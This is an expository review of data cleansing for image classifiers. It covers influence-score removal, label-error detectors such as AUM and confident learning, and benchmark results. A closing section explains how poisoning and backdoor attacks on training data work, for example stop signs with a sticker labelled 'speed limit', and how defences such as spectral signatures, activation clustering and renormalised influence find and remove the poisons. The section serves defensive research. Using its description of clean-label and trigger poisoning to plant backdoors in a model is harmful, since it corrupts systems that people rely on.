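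On MNIST, accuracy peaked when 5,000 digits, a tenth of the training set, were removed. The standard deviation between runs at that point was 0.0837 percentage points, or about eight test digits. This peak may help interpret the ambiguous sentence in the earlier paper. If one-epoch scores work on MNIST when thousands of digits are removed, the wider of the two significant ranges more likely belongs to MNIST than to full SGD-influence. This is only weak evidence, since the networks and batch sizes differed.

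MNIST is unlikely to contain 5,000 faulty digits, but removing that many can still help because an image can have a slightly harmful score without a visible defect. There may be thousands of such images, since estimated harm and help balance at a minimum of the training loss. A gain from removing them would fit the idea that influence removal works partly by adjusting the model to the validation data. The peak was identified using test accuracy, so a user who chose how many images to remove without looking at the test set should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

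### Training with 10% wrong labels

Removing harmful examples helps more when the dataset contains many errors. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* scores training examples for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a variant of SGD. Each SAM step shifts the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. The aim is to find parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The paper's score adds up an example's gradients at these shifted points over several saved checkpoints and compares the total with the validation gradient. Like TracIn, it leaves out the Hessian.

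In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 10% wrong labels, deleting the 25% of images with the most harmful scores raised accuracy by about six percentage points. The deleted images included correctly labelled ones amounting to at least 15% of the dataset, but the gain from removing errors evidently outweighed that loss. Random deletion gave the unstable curve described earlier. Deleting the images rated most helpful lowered accuracy on several datasets, so the score was informative for helpful images too.

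A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 compared this score with two other influence methods. Before removal, the network classified 81.3% of the test images correctly. Deleting the worst-scoring 10% and retraining raised accuracy to 84.2% with this score, and to 83.2% with both TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, and influence functions that use EK-FAC. The score's lead of one percentage point is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the order of the methods is uncertain. The experiment did not include random removal, and it is unclear from the description whether the labels included the added errors.

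### Random controls in other settings

*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) applies influence scores to networks that train on one dataset (pretraining) before learning a second task. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, removing the 10% of pretraining images with the most harmful estimated effect on the second task raised accuracy on that task from 58.15% to 58.36%. Removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. This order matches the theory, but the difference of 0.28 percentage points between the two methods is hard to separate from training noise without many repeated runs.

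In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) compared influence-based removal with random removal on four datasets, a year before their work on outlier gradients. The datasets were census records, bank marketing records, social media comments and photographs of faces from CelebA. For the photographs, the task was to tell whether a person was smiling. The classifier received only 39 features that CelebA's creators had extracted from the photographs, so the experiment is closer to work on tables than to training an image classifier.

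The main model was logistic regression, which suits the Koh and Liang estimate because its loss is convex. Chhabra and colleagues removed up to 5% of the training data and never deleted an example whose estimated influence was helpful. Accuracy rose by 10% on the bank records but barely changed on the other three datasets, including CelebA. They suggest that the models for the other three datasets were already about as good as logistic regression could be, since the scores of the deleted examples quickly approached zero. With a small neural network instead, influence removal improved accuracy on all four datasets, while random removal did not and sometimes reduced it.

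The same procedure had larger effects on other measures. When Chhabra and colleagues replaced the ordinary validation loss with a measure of fairness between groups, or with the loss on deliberately altered inputs, deletion improved those measures substantially and random deletion did not. Even when a classifier's accuracy has little room to improve, some training examples can evidently make it less fair or easier to fool.

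*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (November 2026) uses a trained model to flag training examples whose labels are probably wrong, then removes them and retrains with the original training settings and random seed. Across 22 settings with noisy labels, each run five times, removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy in every setting, by 11.6 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. On clean labels, the method flagged at most 1.2% of the training set, and removing those examples changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 points.

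## Finding wrong labels and corrupted images when the faults are known

Retraining shows whether a removal helped the model, but it doesn't show how many of the deleted images were faulty. Nobody has a full list of the faults in an ordinary dataset, so researchers often add faults themselves, record what they changed, and check each method's ranking of the training images against that record.

### How a fault-injection test works

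1. Start with a dataset whose labels are mostly correct. Flip some labels, damage some images or add images from another source.
2. Train a model on the result and score every training example.
3. Sort the examples from most to least suspicious, and count how many of the injected faults appear near the top.

Recall is the share of all faults that are among the checked examples, and precision is the share of checked examples that are faulty. If a share $\eta$ of the examples is faulty, checking a share $b$ in random order finds a share $b$ of the faults on average, while a perfect ranking finds a share $b/\eta$, up to all of them. With 20% wrong labels, checking 20% of the examples finds a fifth of the errors on average in random order and all of them with a perfect ranking. Precision and recall are equal in this case because the number of checked examples equals the number of faults.

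The record also determines what counts as an error, which is otherwise hard to define. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) suggest calling a label wrong if its true probability, given the input, is below some threshold, but nobody knows these probabilities for real images.

How easily wrong labels can be found depends on their pattern as well as their number. Under uniform label noise with $C$ classes and noise rate $\epsilon$, a label changes to each of the other classes with probability $\epsilon/(C-1)$. With ten classes and 20% noise, about 2.2% of cat images are labelled "dog", 2.2% "truck", and so on. Under class-dependent noise, some confusions are more common than others. In the extreme case, every wrongly labelled cat has the label "dog", which amounts to a fifth of all cat images. A network can learn that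 pattern, which makes each error look less surprising.

Good detection doesn't guarantee a better model, as the half-moon experiment showed. The record of known faults also omits faults that were in the dataset from the start. If a detector flags a confusing digit that nobody altered, it counts as a false alarm, even if deleting the digit would improve the model.

### Four signals from the same influence estimates

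Myrtakis and colleagues compared four ways of turning influence estimates into a suspicion score. All four used TracIn on the network's last layer, so the differences between them come from how they combine the estimates.

| Signal | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Self-influence | The example's influence on its own loss |
| Marginal influence | The sum of its influences on the validation examples |
| Average absolute influence | The average size of those influences, ignoring their signs |
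| GD-class | A separate sum for each class, of which it keeps the smallest |

The image experiments used a tenth each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In the main tests, 10% of the training examples had faults. The researchers fine-tuned networks pretrained on other data and ran every test five times. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They set the cut-off from the known number of faults, so the F1 score should be close to the share of faults found.

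Self-influence was the best signal for uniform label noise. It became less accurate when the noise rate fell, and much less accurate when the errors were confined to one class, especially in networks trained from scratch on tabular data. Confining the errors to one class also reduced their number, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having fewer errors from the effect of having them all in one class.

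When fewer labels are wrong, a smaller share of the flagged images will be faulty, even if the scores separate good and bad labels equally well. Suppose a cut-off catches 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 images with 200 errors, it flags 180 errors and 40 correct labels, so 82% of the flagged images are faulty. With only 10 errors, it flags 9 errors and about 50 correct labels, so only 15% are faulty. A method tested at 20% noise will therefore look better than it would on a dataset with 1% noise.

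None of the four signals could find corrupted or foreign images. The corrupted images came from versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with altered brightness or added stripes. The researchers took the foreign images from one class of another dataset, such as clothing added to the digits, and gave them a label from the dataset they were added to. The network learned to classify the foreign images with 100% accuracy.

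This is probably because similar faults reinforce one another. If dozens of handbag images are labelled "3", the network can still learn the same association from the others when one is removed, so each has low self-influence. An isolation forest has the same problem with dense clusters of anomalies. A striped digit with a correct label may do even less harm, since the network can still recognise the digit.

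The faults that self-influence detects can also depend on which training epochs are counted. Myrtakis and colleagues made one class artificially rare in two tabular datasets. Self-influence summed over the whole training run missed these rare examples, but self-influence from the first epoch alone identified all of them in one dataset and reached an F1 score of about 0.6 in the other.

### How influences cancel in a sum

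Marginal influence performed worst, which Myrtakis and colleagues attribute to positive and negative influences cancelling out. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Training on it might help with two validation images of dogs, with influences of +2 and +1, and hurt on two of cats, with influences of −2 and −1. The sum is zero, the same as for an image that affects nothing. The average absolute influence is 1.5, which would distinguish the photograph from an image that affects nothing, but not from one that helped with all four by the same amounts. GD-class would keep the cats' total of −3.

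Cancellation can be acceptable for data cleansing. The sum is the validation influence multiplied by the number of validation examples, so a sum of zero means that deleting the image should leave the average validation loss unchanged. The sum doesn't reveal the wrong label, but it correctly predicts that removing the image would bring no overall gain.

The ranking direction may also have contributed to the poor result. Myrtakis and colleagues write that they sorted every signal from highest to lowest and treated the highest scores as the most suspicious. In their version of TracIn, a positive influence on a validation example means that the training example helps, so the most helpful examples would have the highest summed influence. If the code follows this description, the marginal influence ranking treated the most helpful examples as the most suspicious, and the GD-class ranking may have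 done the same. The self-influence result doesn't have this problem.

### Diff-In and 20% wrong labels

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, tested a wider range of influence estimators, including a new one called Diff-In. Like SGD-influence, it estimates the gap $d_t$ between a training run with an example and the same run without it. It does so by adding up estimates of how much the gap changes at each step:

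$$d_{t+1}-d_t\approx-\frac{t\,\eta_t^2}{N}\left(H_B\,g_z+H_z\,g_B\right)$$

Here $g_z$ and $H_z$ are the gradient and Hessian for the example, $g_B$ and $H_B$ are those for a random batch, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $N$ is the number of training examples. The first product describes how training on the example changes the gradients of other examples, and the second describes how training on other examples changes the example's gradient. The factor $t$ replaces a sum over all earlier steps. Diff-In evaluates the formula at about five saved checkpoints and computes each product from the difference between two gradients, so it never builds a Hessian.

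Tan and colleagues prove an error bound that grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, whereas the bound for SGD-influence grows exponentially. But the main term of their bound doesn't shrink as the training set grows, while the effect of a single example normally does, so the bound can't guarantee a correct ranking on a large dataset.

For the detection test, they gave wrong labels to 20% of the training images, chosen uniformly at random, in CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller set with 200 classes). They then trained a ResNet on each dataset and ranked the images. The next table gives the percentage of wrong labels found, averaged over five runs. All the influence methods use self-influence except in the row for validation influence.

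| Score | CIFAR-100, top 20% | CIFAR-100, top 50% | Tiny ImageNet, top 20% | ImageNet, top 20% | ImageNet, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Loss | 28.7 | 69.1 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 52.8 |
| Koh and Liang | 42.2 | 65.3 | 21.1 | 19.1 | 52.8 |
| EK-FAC | 42.8 | 72.0 | 25.4 | 17.2 | 51.3 |
| GEX | 80.0 | 89.0 | 72.7 | 23.1 | 54.5 |
| TracIn | 79.5 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
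| Diff-In, validation influence | 84.3 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 47.2 | 67.8 |
| Diff-In, self-influence | **91.4** | **98.2** | **88.2** | **53.6** | **69.6** |

The paper calls these figures precision, but its formula divides the number of errors found by the total number of errors, which is recall. If 20% of the labels are wrong, precision at a 50% budget can't exceed 40%.

Methods that follow the training run did much better than the Koh and Liang estimate, which uses only the final parameters. On ImageNet, checking the 20% of examples ranked highest by the Koh and Liang score found no more errors than checking 20% at random, and even Diff-In's top 20% missed almost half of the errors. The Koh and Liang score did better when Tan and colleagues changed 20% of the answers in a set of school mathematics problems and fine-tuned a language model on it. Its top 20% included 67.2% of the changed answers,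 compared with 78.4% for TracIn and 86.1% for Diff-In.

Validation influence found slightly fewer wrong labels than self-influence. Self-influence doesn't distinguish helpful images from harmful ones, but this matters little when a fifth of the labels are wrong, because most of the images it ranks highest are mislabeled.

Tan and colleagues left SGD-influence out of the detection test because it took more than 100 seconds per image. That time is plausible for self-influence, which needs a separate backward pass for every image, but Hara and colleagues' method gets the validation influence of all images from a single pass. In a smaller test on CIFAR-100, the correlation between estimated and actual leave-one-out effects was 0.75 for Diff-In, 0.67 for SGD-influence and 0.33 for Koh and Liang's method. Each correlation was calculated on the 30 images that the method rated most influential, so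 the three figures are based on different sets of images.

### What perfect removal is worth

Tan and colleagues also retrained each network after removing every wrong label. The next table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Original labels, all images | 20% wrong labels | All wrong labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3 | 39.7 | 45.7 |
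| ImageNet | 76.4 | 61.3 | 72.9 |

On CIFAR-100, the wrong labels lower accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, and removing exactly the mislabeled images recovers 3.4 of them. The other 4.0 points are lost because the model trains on 40,000 images instead of 50,000. Correcting the labels instead of removing the images would recover those points too. On ImageNet, removal recovers 11.6 of the 15.1 points lost.

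The paper doesn't report accuracy after deleting the images that each method flagged, so it doesn't show how much accuracy improves with better detection. The share of wrong labels left can be calculated from the recall figures. CIFAR-100 had 10,000 wrong labels, and deleting the top 10,000 images would leave 40,000, of which about 2% would be mislabelled after using Diff-In, 5% after TracIn and 14% after Koh and Liang. The difference in accuracy between Diff-In and TracIn may be small, since removing every error gains only 3.4 points.

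In another experiment, Tan and colleagues started with a known list of wrong labels and tried to undo their effect without retraining. They added up the estimated parameter change for each wrong label and applied the total to the trained network. With Diff-In, accuracy rose to 73.6% on CIFAR-100 and 68.3% on ImageNet. With the Koh and Liang estimate, accuracy fell slightly to 70.4% on CIFAR-100 but rose to 64.3% on ImageNet. This test is harder than ranking because errors in the size of each estimate add up.

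### Keeping 80% of a dataset without added errors

Deleting low-scoring images can also reduce accuracy more than random deletion when the data contains few errors. Tan and colleagues scored the images of CIFAR-100, this time without added errors, by how much they estimated that removing each one would raise the average training loss. They then retrained on the highest-scoring images. Keeping 80% by the Koh and Liang score gave an accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 74.1% for a random 80% and 78.1% for the full set. TracIn gave 72.3%, also below random, and Diff-In gave 75.3%.

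The score measured influence on the training loss and used no held-out data, so this result doesn't mean that removing harmful images lowers accuracy. As in the CIFAR-10N comparison, a Koh and Liang score based on the training loss mostly reflects unfinished training. The ranking evidently wasn't random, because it discarded images the network needed. Random removal was a strong baseline here because it lowered accuracy by only 4 points and kept the mix of images intact.

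### Area under the margin

Some detectors use neither influence nor outlier detection and simply record the network's predictions during training. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, record how strongly the network favours an image's given label over the best alternative. If $o_i^{(t)}(x)$ is the network's raw output for class $i$ in epoch $t$, the area under the margin, or AUM, is

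$$\text{AUM}(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(o_y^{(t)}(x)-\max_{i\neq y}o_i^{(t)}(x)\right)$$

If a bird is labelled "dog", its own gradient pushes the network towards "dog", while the gradients of correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". The second push is stronger for much of training, so the mislabelled image's margin is negative. Averaging the margin over epochs matters because in a single epoch it fluctuates too much to separate good labels from bad ones consistently.

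The method also determines how many images to remove. Pleiss and colleagues move a random sample of training images into an extra, fake class. The network can only memorise these labels, so the AUM of these images indicates the typical AUM of a mislabelled image. They treat any other image that scores below the 99th percentile of the fake class as mislabelled. A second run with a different sample checks the images that were moved in the first. Both runs stop before the learning rate first drops, so together they take about as long as one normal training run.

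The table shows test error in per cent before removal, after removal by AUM, and after removal of exactly the labels that the researchers changed. In the class-dependent tests, every wrong label is the class that follows the true one in a fixed order.

| Training data | No removal | AUM removal | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 25.0 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 43.3 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
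| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 83.4 | 45.6 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 50.4 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 62.5 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% class-dependent | 23.7 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 43.7 | 41.3 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 61.8 | 59.8 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10, no added errors | 8.1 | 7.9 | |
| CIFAR-100, no added errors | 33.0 | 31.8 | |

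On CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise, AUM removal gave a lower error than perfect removal. Pleiss and colleagues suggest this is because AUM also finds ambiguous or mislabelled images in the original dataset, which perfect removal keeps. Removing 13% of the original CIFAR-100 lowered the error by 1.2 points (last row), which supports their explanation. Removing random images from CIFAR-100 raised the error at every budget they tried. Perfect removal of the injected errors is therefore a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit.

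The gain from removal depends heavily on how the network is trained. With 20% uniform label noise on CIFAR-100, the ordinary network of Pleiss and colleagues had an error of 50.4%, while that of Tan and colleagues had 29.3%. Removing exactly the mislabelled examples lowered the error by 14.9 points for the first network and 3.4 for the second. A large gain can therefore be partly due to a baseline that is especially vulnerable to wrong labels.

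AUM barely worked with 40% class-dependent noise. If 40% of the birds have the label "dog", the network learns to give any bird a fairly high score for "dog". The wrongly labelled birds then look much less suspicious than the fake class, and the cut-off misses most of them. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that constructing the fake class differently might help. A method that changes the loss function instead of deleting images had a 16.0% error on CIFAR-10 in this setting.

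Detectors can also remove too many images. On CIFAR-100 without added errors, another detector, which filters the data by repeated cross-validation, flagged 27% of the images. Removing them raised the classifier's error from 33.0% to 38.2%.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, designed a detector for class-dependent noise. It starts with cross-validation. The training set is in four parts, and the predictions for each part come from a network trained on the other three, so no network has memorised the labels it is checking. The method then computes a threshold for each class $j$, which is the average probability of that class among the images $X_j$ that have its label:

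$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p_j(x)$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. An image labelled "fox" with a dog probability of 0.85 passes the dog threshold, so the method counts it as a dog mislabelled as a fox. Another image labelled "fox", with a dog probability of 0.7 and a fox probability of 0.3, meets neither threshold and stays. A simple rule that flags every disagreement between label and prediction would remove both images. Separate thresholds account for the network being more confident about some classes than others.

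The counts for each pair of classes also give an estimate of how often one class is mistaken for another. The method estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet were labelled "projectile", a broader class. After deleting the suspect images, Northcutt and colleagues give more weight to classes that lost many images. They report that this moderately raised a ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and that the method did better than seven other methods on CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise.

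They also prove that the method finds every wrong label if the errors depend only on the true class and each predicted probability is accurate enough to fall on the correct side of its threshold. But real labelling errors often depend on the image itself, because people are more likely to mislabel a blurred photo of a cat than a clear one. The method also ignores images for which every class probability is low. This prevents foreign images from distorting the counts, but the method won't flag them.

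Human judgement is the only available record of errors that were already in a dataset. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the errors that confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 with those that people recognised, and found that they did not match. It advises caution in using the flagged set as a substitute for human judgements.

### A benchmark of label-error detectors

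*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares AUM, confident learning and many related detectors on the same networks. Each method could flag as many images as there were wrong labels. The next table shows the percentage of wrong labels found, calculated from the share missed. "Averaged probabilities", a variant the paper proposes, averages the class probabilities over all epochs and then computes a margin from the logarithms of those averages.

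| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | CIFAR-10, 20% class-dependent | CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | CIFAR-100, 20% class-dependent | CIFAR-10N Aggregate (9%) | CIFAR-10N Worst (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at one epoch | 91.0 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 50.7 | 66.1 | 84.2 |
| AUM | **92.9** | 91.7 | **91.0** | 77.9 | 76.2 | 86.9 |
| Averaged probabilities | 92.8 | **93.9** | 90.5 | **82.3** | **76.6** | **87.4** |
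| Confident learning | 76.2 | 76.9 | 60.4 | 55.5 | 47.5 | 72.2 |

The bold figures mark the best of these four methods. A few other detectors did better in individual columns, but averaged probabilities were near the top in all of them. Class-dependent errors were much harder to find on CIFAR-100, where a method that used only the loss found about half. Human errors were also harder to find, at least when there were few of them. On Food-101N, a collection of food photographs with real labelling errors, no method found more than 67%.

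The fixed budget puts confident learning at a disadvantage, because the method normally determines how many images to flag. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with every method flagging the number of images that confident learning flagged. On CIFAR-100 with uniform noise, confident learning missed 39.3% of the errors, while averaged probabilities missed 3.4%. Cross-validation didn't reliably help. AUM found fewer errors when its predictions came from networks that hadn't trained on the image, perhaps because each of those networks had less training data.

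The benchmark contains no influence scores, and the detection test by Tan and colleagues doesn't include AUM. They used different networks, but both used CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise and checked 20% of the images. AUM found 91.0% of the errors in the benchmark, and Diff-In found 91.4% in the detection test. For this kind of error, recording the network's predictions seems to work about as well as the most accurate influence estimate, and it needs no extra gradients. This is expected because last-layer gradients stay large while the network keeps predicting a different label from the one given, so TracIn's self-influence measures much the same thing as AUM.

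The loss found 87.5% of the errors in the study by Pickler and colleagues but 28.7% in the one by Tan and colleagues. Pickler and colleagues measured the loss at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which usually comes before a network has memorised most wrong labels. Tan and colleagues probably measured it after their network had memorised these labels. If so, the choice of checkpoint may also partly explain the poor results for the Koh and Liang estimate, and an earlier checkpoint might have narrowed its gap to TracIn and Diff-In.

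### One-sided errors in digits and chest X-rays

Labelling errors in medicine can be one-sided, for example if doctors miss a disease more often than they wrongly diagnose it. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* tested the Koh and Liang estimate on this kind of error. The first experiment used only the fours and nines of MNIST and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. To make the calculation feasible, it kept only the diagonal of the Hessian. It averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the network misclassified.

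A cut-off on the scores that caught almost 90% of the flipped nines (about 1,070) flagged only 0.4% of the other images (about 42). This is encouraging because self-influence had performed poorly in Myrtakis and colleagues' tests when one class contained all the errors. Averaging over misclassified images may have helped by limiting cancellation. If most of those images were nines that the network misclassified as fours, nearly every flipped nine would have a harmful influence on them. However, the method needs correct labels for the test images, and the experimenters could see which labels had been flipped when they compared cut-offs.

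The second experiment used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The network had to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the experimenters changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. The flipped images again tended to have more harmful scores, but many correctly labelled scans scored as badly, so no cut-off separated the two groups cleanly. The paper suggests that the network may not have learned the complex structure of the scans, and that computing the Hessian for only the last layer may have made the scores less reliable. The two experiments used different images, networks and Hessian approximations, so we can't tell which difference made the separation worse.

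## Finding and removing poisoned examples

Accidental labelling errors are mostly independent of one another. An attacker can plant training examples that work together towards a chosen result.

Some attacks lower a model's accuracy on everything. Others target a single unaltered image, for example to make the model classify one particular photograph of a dog as a bird. A backdoor attack trains the model to assign a chosen class to any image that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, give the example of adding stop signs with a sticker to the training set under the label "speed limit". The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. Many poisoned examples have wrong labels, but in a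 clean-label attack the attacker changes only the pixels, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the poisoning.

The kind of attack determines which scores can find it. Poisons that lower overall accuracy raise the validation loss, so validation influence is a natural way to look for them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, note that influence functions might detect such attacks but do not directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on typical test images.

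### Why clean validation images are not enough

Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Their networks still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, like a network trained on clean data, but most of the networks put about 90% or more of the triggered images in the attacker's class. Removing the poisons would therefore barely change the loss on clean validation images, so their validation influence is close to zero. An attack on a single input is just as hard to detect from the average validation loss. Even if the target were among 10,000 validation images and the poisons raised its loss by 5, the average would rise by only 0.0005.

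Influence scores can identify poisoned examples if they are computed on a query input that the attack affects, instead of on the validation set. If the query is an image containing the trigger, paired with its correct label, the poisons raise its loss and get negative scores. If it is paired with the wrong label that the network predicts, the poisons support that prediction and get large positive scores. Defences usually use the predicted label, so they remove the examples with the highest scores instead of the lowest.

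Even with a good query, similar poisons are hard to detect, as with the handbags labelled "3", because deleting one changes almost nothing when 499 others carry the same trigger. The network also learns the trigger quickly and predicts its label with high confidence. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that poisoned examples often have a low loss early in training. Detectors that look for a high loss or a negative margin, as many label-error detectors do, would rank the poisons among the least suspicious images.

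Random removal fails because it deletes poisoned and clean images at about the same rate. If 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, deleting a random 5% of the set removes about 25 poisoned images and leaves about 475. To remove 80% of the poisoned images this way, a user would have to delete about 80% of the data.

### Spectral signatures

Outlier defences need no affected input. They rely on the network having learned features that separate triggered images from the others in the same class. Tran and colleagues use a direction in feature space for this:

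1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the features of every training image at one of the later layers.
2. For each class, subtract the average feature vector $\bar r$ from each image's features $r_i$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these centred features vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
4. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction, $\tau_i=\langle r_i-\bar r,\ v\rangle^2$.
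5. Delete the highest-scoring images in each class and retrain from scratch.

The method works if the poisons are far enough from the clean images to determine $v$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned and the averages of the two groups are a distance $m$ apart, the separation adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)m^2$ to the variance along the line between them. Tran and colleagues prove that if $m^2\ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance within each group in any direction, some threshold on the projections catches all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisons and flags less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean images. This condition requires a distance of about $11\sigma$ with 5% poisons and about $24\sigma$ with 1%. At 5%, the threshold could still flag almost as many clean images as there are poisons.

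The signal was strong in practice. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second largest only from 892 to 1,031. The same calculation on raw pixels did not detect the attack.

The main results cover 16 attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 250 or 500 poisons. The method removed every poison in nine of them. After retraining, the share of triggered images classified as the attacker's class was never more than 0.8 percentage points above that of a clean network, and accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisons remained, yet the attack's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a more varied "pets" class.

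The method also deletes many clean images. The user sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method deletes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it deletes 3,750 images across the ten classes, so at least 93% of the deleted images are clean. The paper does not test random removal, but deleting 3,750 images at random would leave about 231 of the 250 poisoned images, so the smaller training set cannot explain the result.

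### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues look for two groups instead of a direction. For one class at a time, they take each image's activations from the last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers, and divide the images into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

K-means always returns two clusters, even when a class has no poisoned images, so the harder step is deciding whether one of them is suspect. Chen and colleagues found that the best test was to train a new network without one cluster and see how it classifies the excluded images. In one poisoned MNIST class, the new network assigned 90% of the excluded images to their original class and only 1% to their given label. A quicker test is to compare the sizes of the clusters. Poisoned classes usually split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned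 one, while clean classes split more evenly, no more unevenly than 70 to 30.

With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs, accuracy was 100% with either 15% or 33% of the stop-sign class poisoned. The researchers then repaired an MNIST network by correcting the labels of the poisoned images and continuing to train, which took 14 epochs instead of the 80 needed to retrain from scratch.

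Those cases combine large shares of poison with conspicuous triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images are hard to tell apart by their features when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Outlier detectors that compare an image with its nearest neighbours can also fail when there are many poisons, because those neighbours may be poisons too. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studied models trained on pictures with captions. When 10% of the data was poisoned, one such detector gave every poison a lower outlier score than every clean example, although at lower rates poisons tended to score higher.

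### Renormalised influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, traced the poor performance of influence scores on poisons to gradient length. They trained a network to tell frogs from airplanes in CIFAR-10, adding 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labeled "airplane". The network then classified every zero in the test images as an airplane, so the planted zeros determined those predictions. Yet none of the four standard influence methods they tried consistently ranked the planted zeros among the five most influential images. The zeros' training losses were often several orders of magnitude lower than the photographs', and an example with a low loss has a short gradient.

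Suppose a two-class network assigns a probability of 99.99% to a poisoned image's label and 90% to a clean image's label. If the two images' feature vectors have the same length, the clean image's last-layer gradient is about 1,000 times as long. The clean image can therefore score higher than the poisoned one even if its gradient barely aligns with the query's and the poisoned image's gradient aligns perfectly.

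Hammoudeh and Lowd remove this effect by dividing each gradient by its length. Applied to TracIn, this gives a score they call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. With $g_i$ and $g_i'$ as the gradients of the training example and the query at checkpoint $i$, it is, up to a constant,

$$\text{GAS}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\langle g_i,\ g_i'\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_i'\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it depends only on their directions. This normalization makes self-influence useless, because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, so the method needs a separate query example. Using several checkpoints helps because poisons may have a high loss only early in training.

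Hammoudeh and Lowd's method can search for a test image that is under attack. For an ordinary test image, the influence scores of the training examples roughly follow a bell curve, but for an image under attack, a group of poisoned examples has scores far out in the upper tail. The method ranks suspicious test images by how heavy that tail is and takes the most anomalous one as the query. It then removes the training examples with extreme scores, retrains the network, and repeats until the network's prediction for the query changes. Recomputing the scores after each round helps find poisoned examples that others had hidden.

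The removal tests used randomly selected targets known to be under attack. In two-class CIFAR-10 tasks with 150 backdoor images among 10,000, GAS removed 87.6% of the poisons and 0.5% of the clean images, or about 131 poisons and 49 clean images. Test accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. In a clean-label attack on one image, with 50 poisons among 25,000 training images, GAS removed 65.1% of the poisons and 0.02% of the clean images.

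The attack's success rate on the chosen query necessarily fell to zero in both cases, because removal continues until the prediction changes. The backdoor's success rate on other triggered images is more informative. It fell from 90.5% to 11.9%, and to 6.7% with a version that normalises each layer's gradient separately.

### Delta-Influence

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) also starts from one affected test image, but measures how influence scores change when that image is altered. The method first uses EK-FAC to compute every training image's influence on the network's wrong prediction. It then gives the test image a random label, alters it by blurring, rotating or recolouring, and recomputes the scores. The poisons supported the original prediction, so their scores should fall sharply, while those of most clean images should change little or in no consistent direction. The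 method repeats this with several alterations and flags the training images whose scores fall far enough in nearly all of them.

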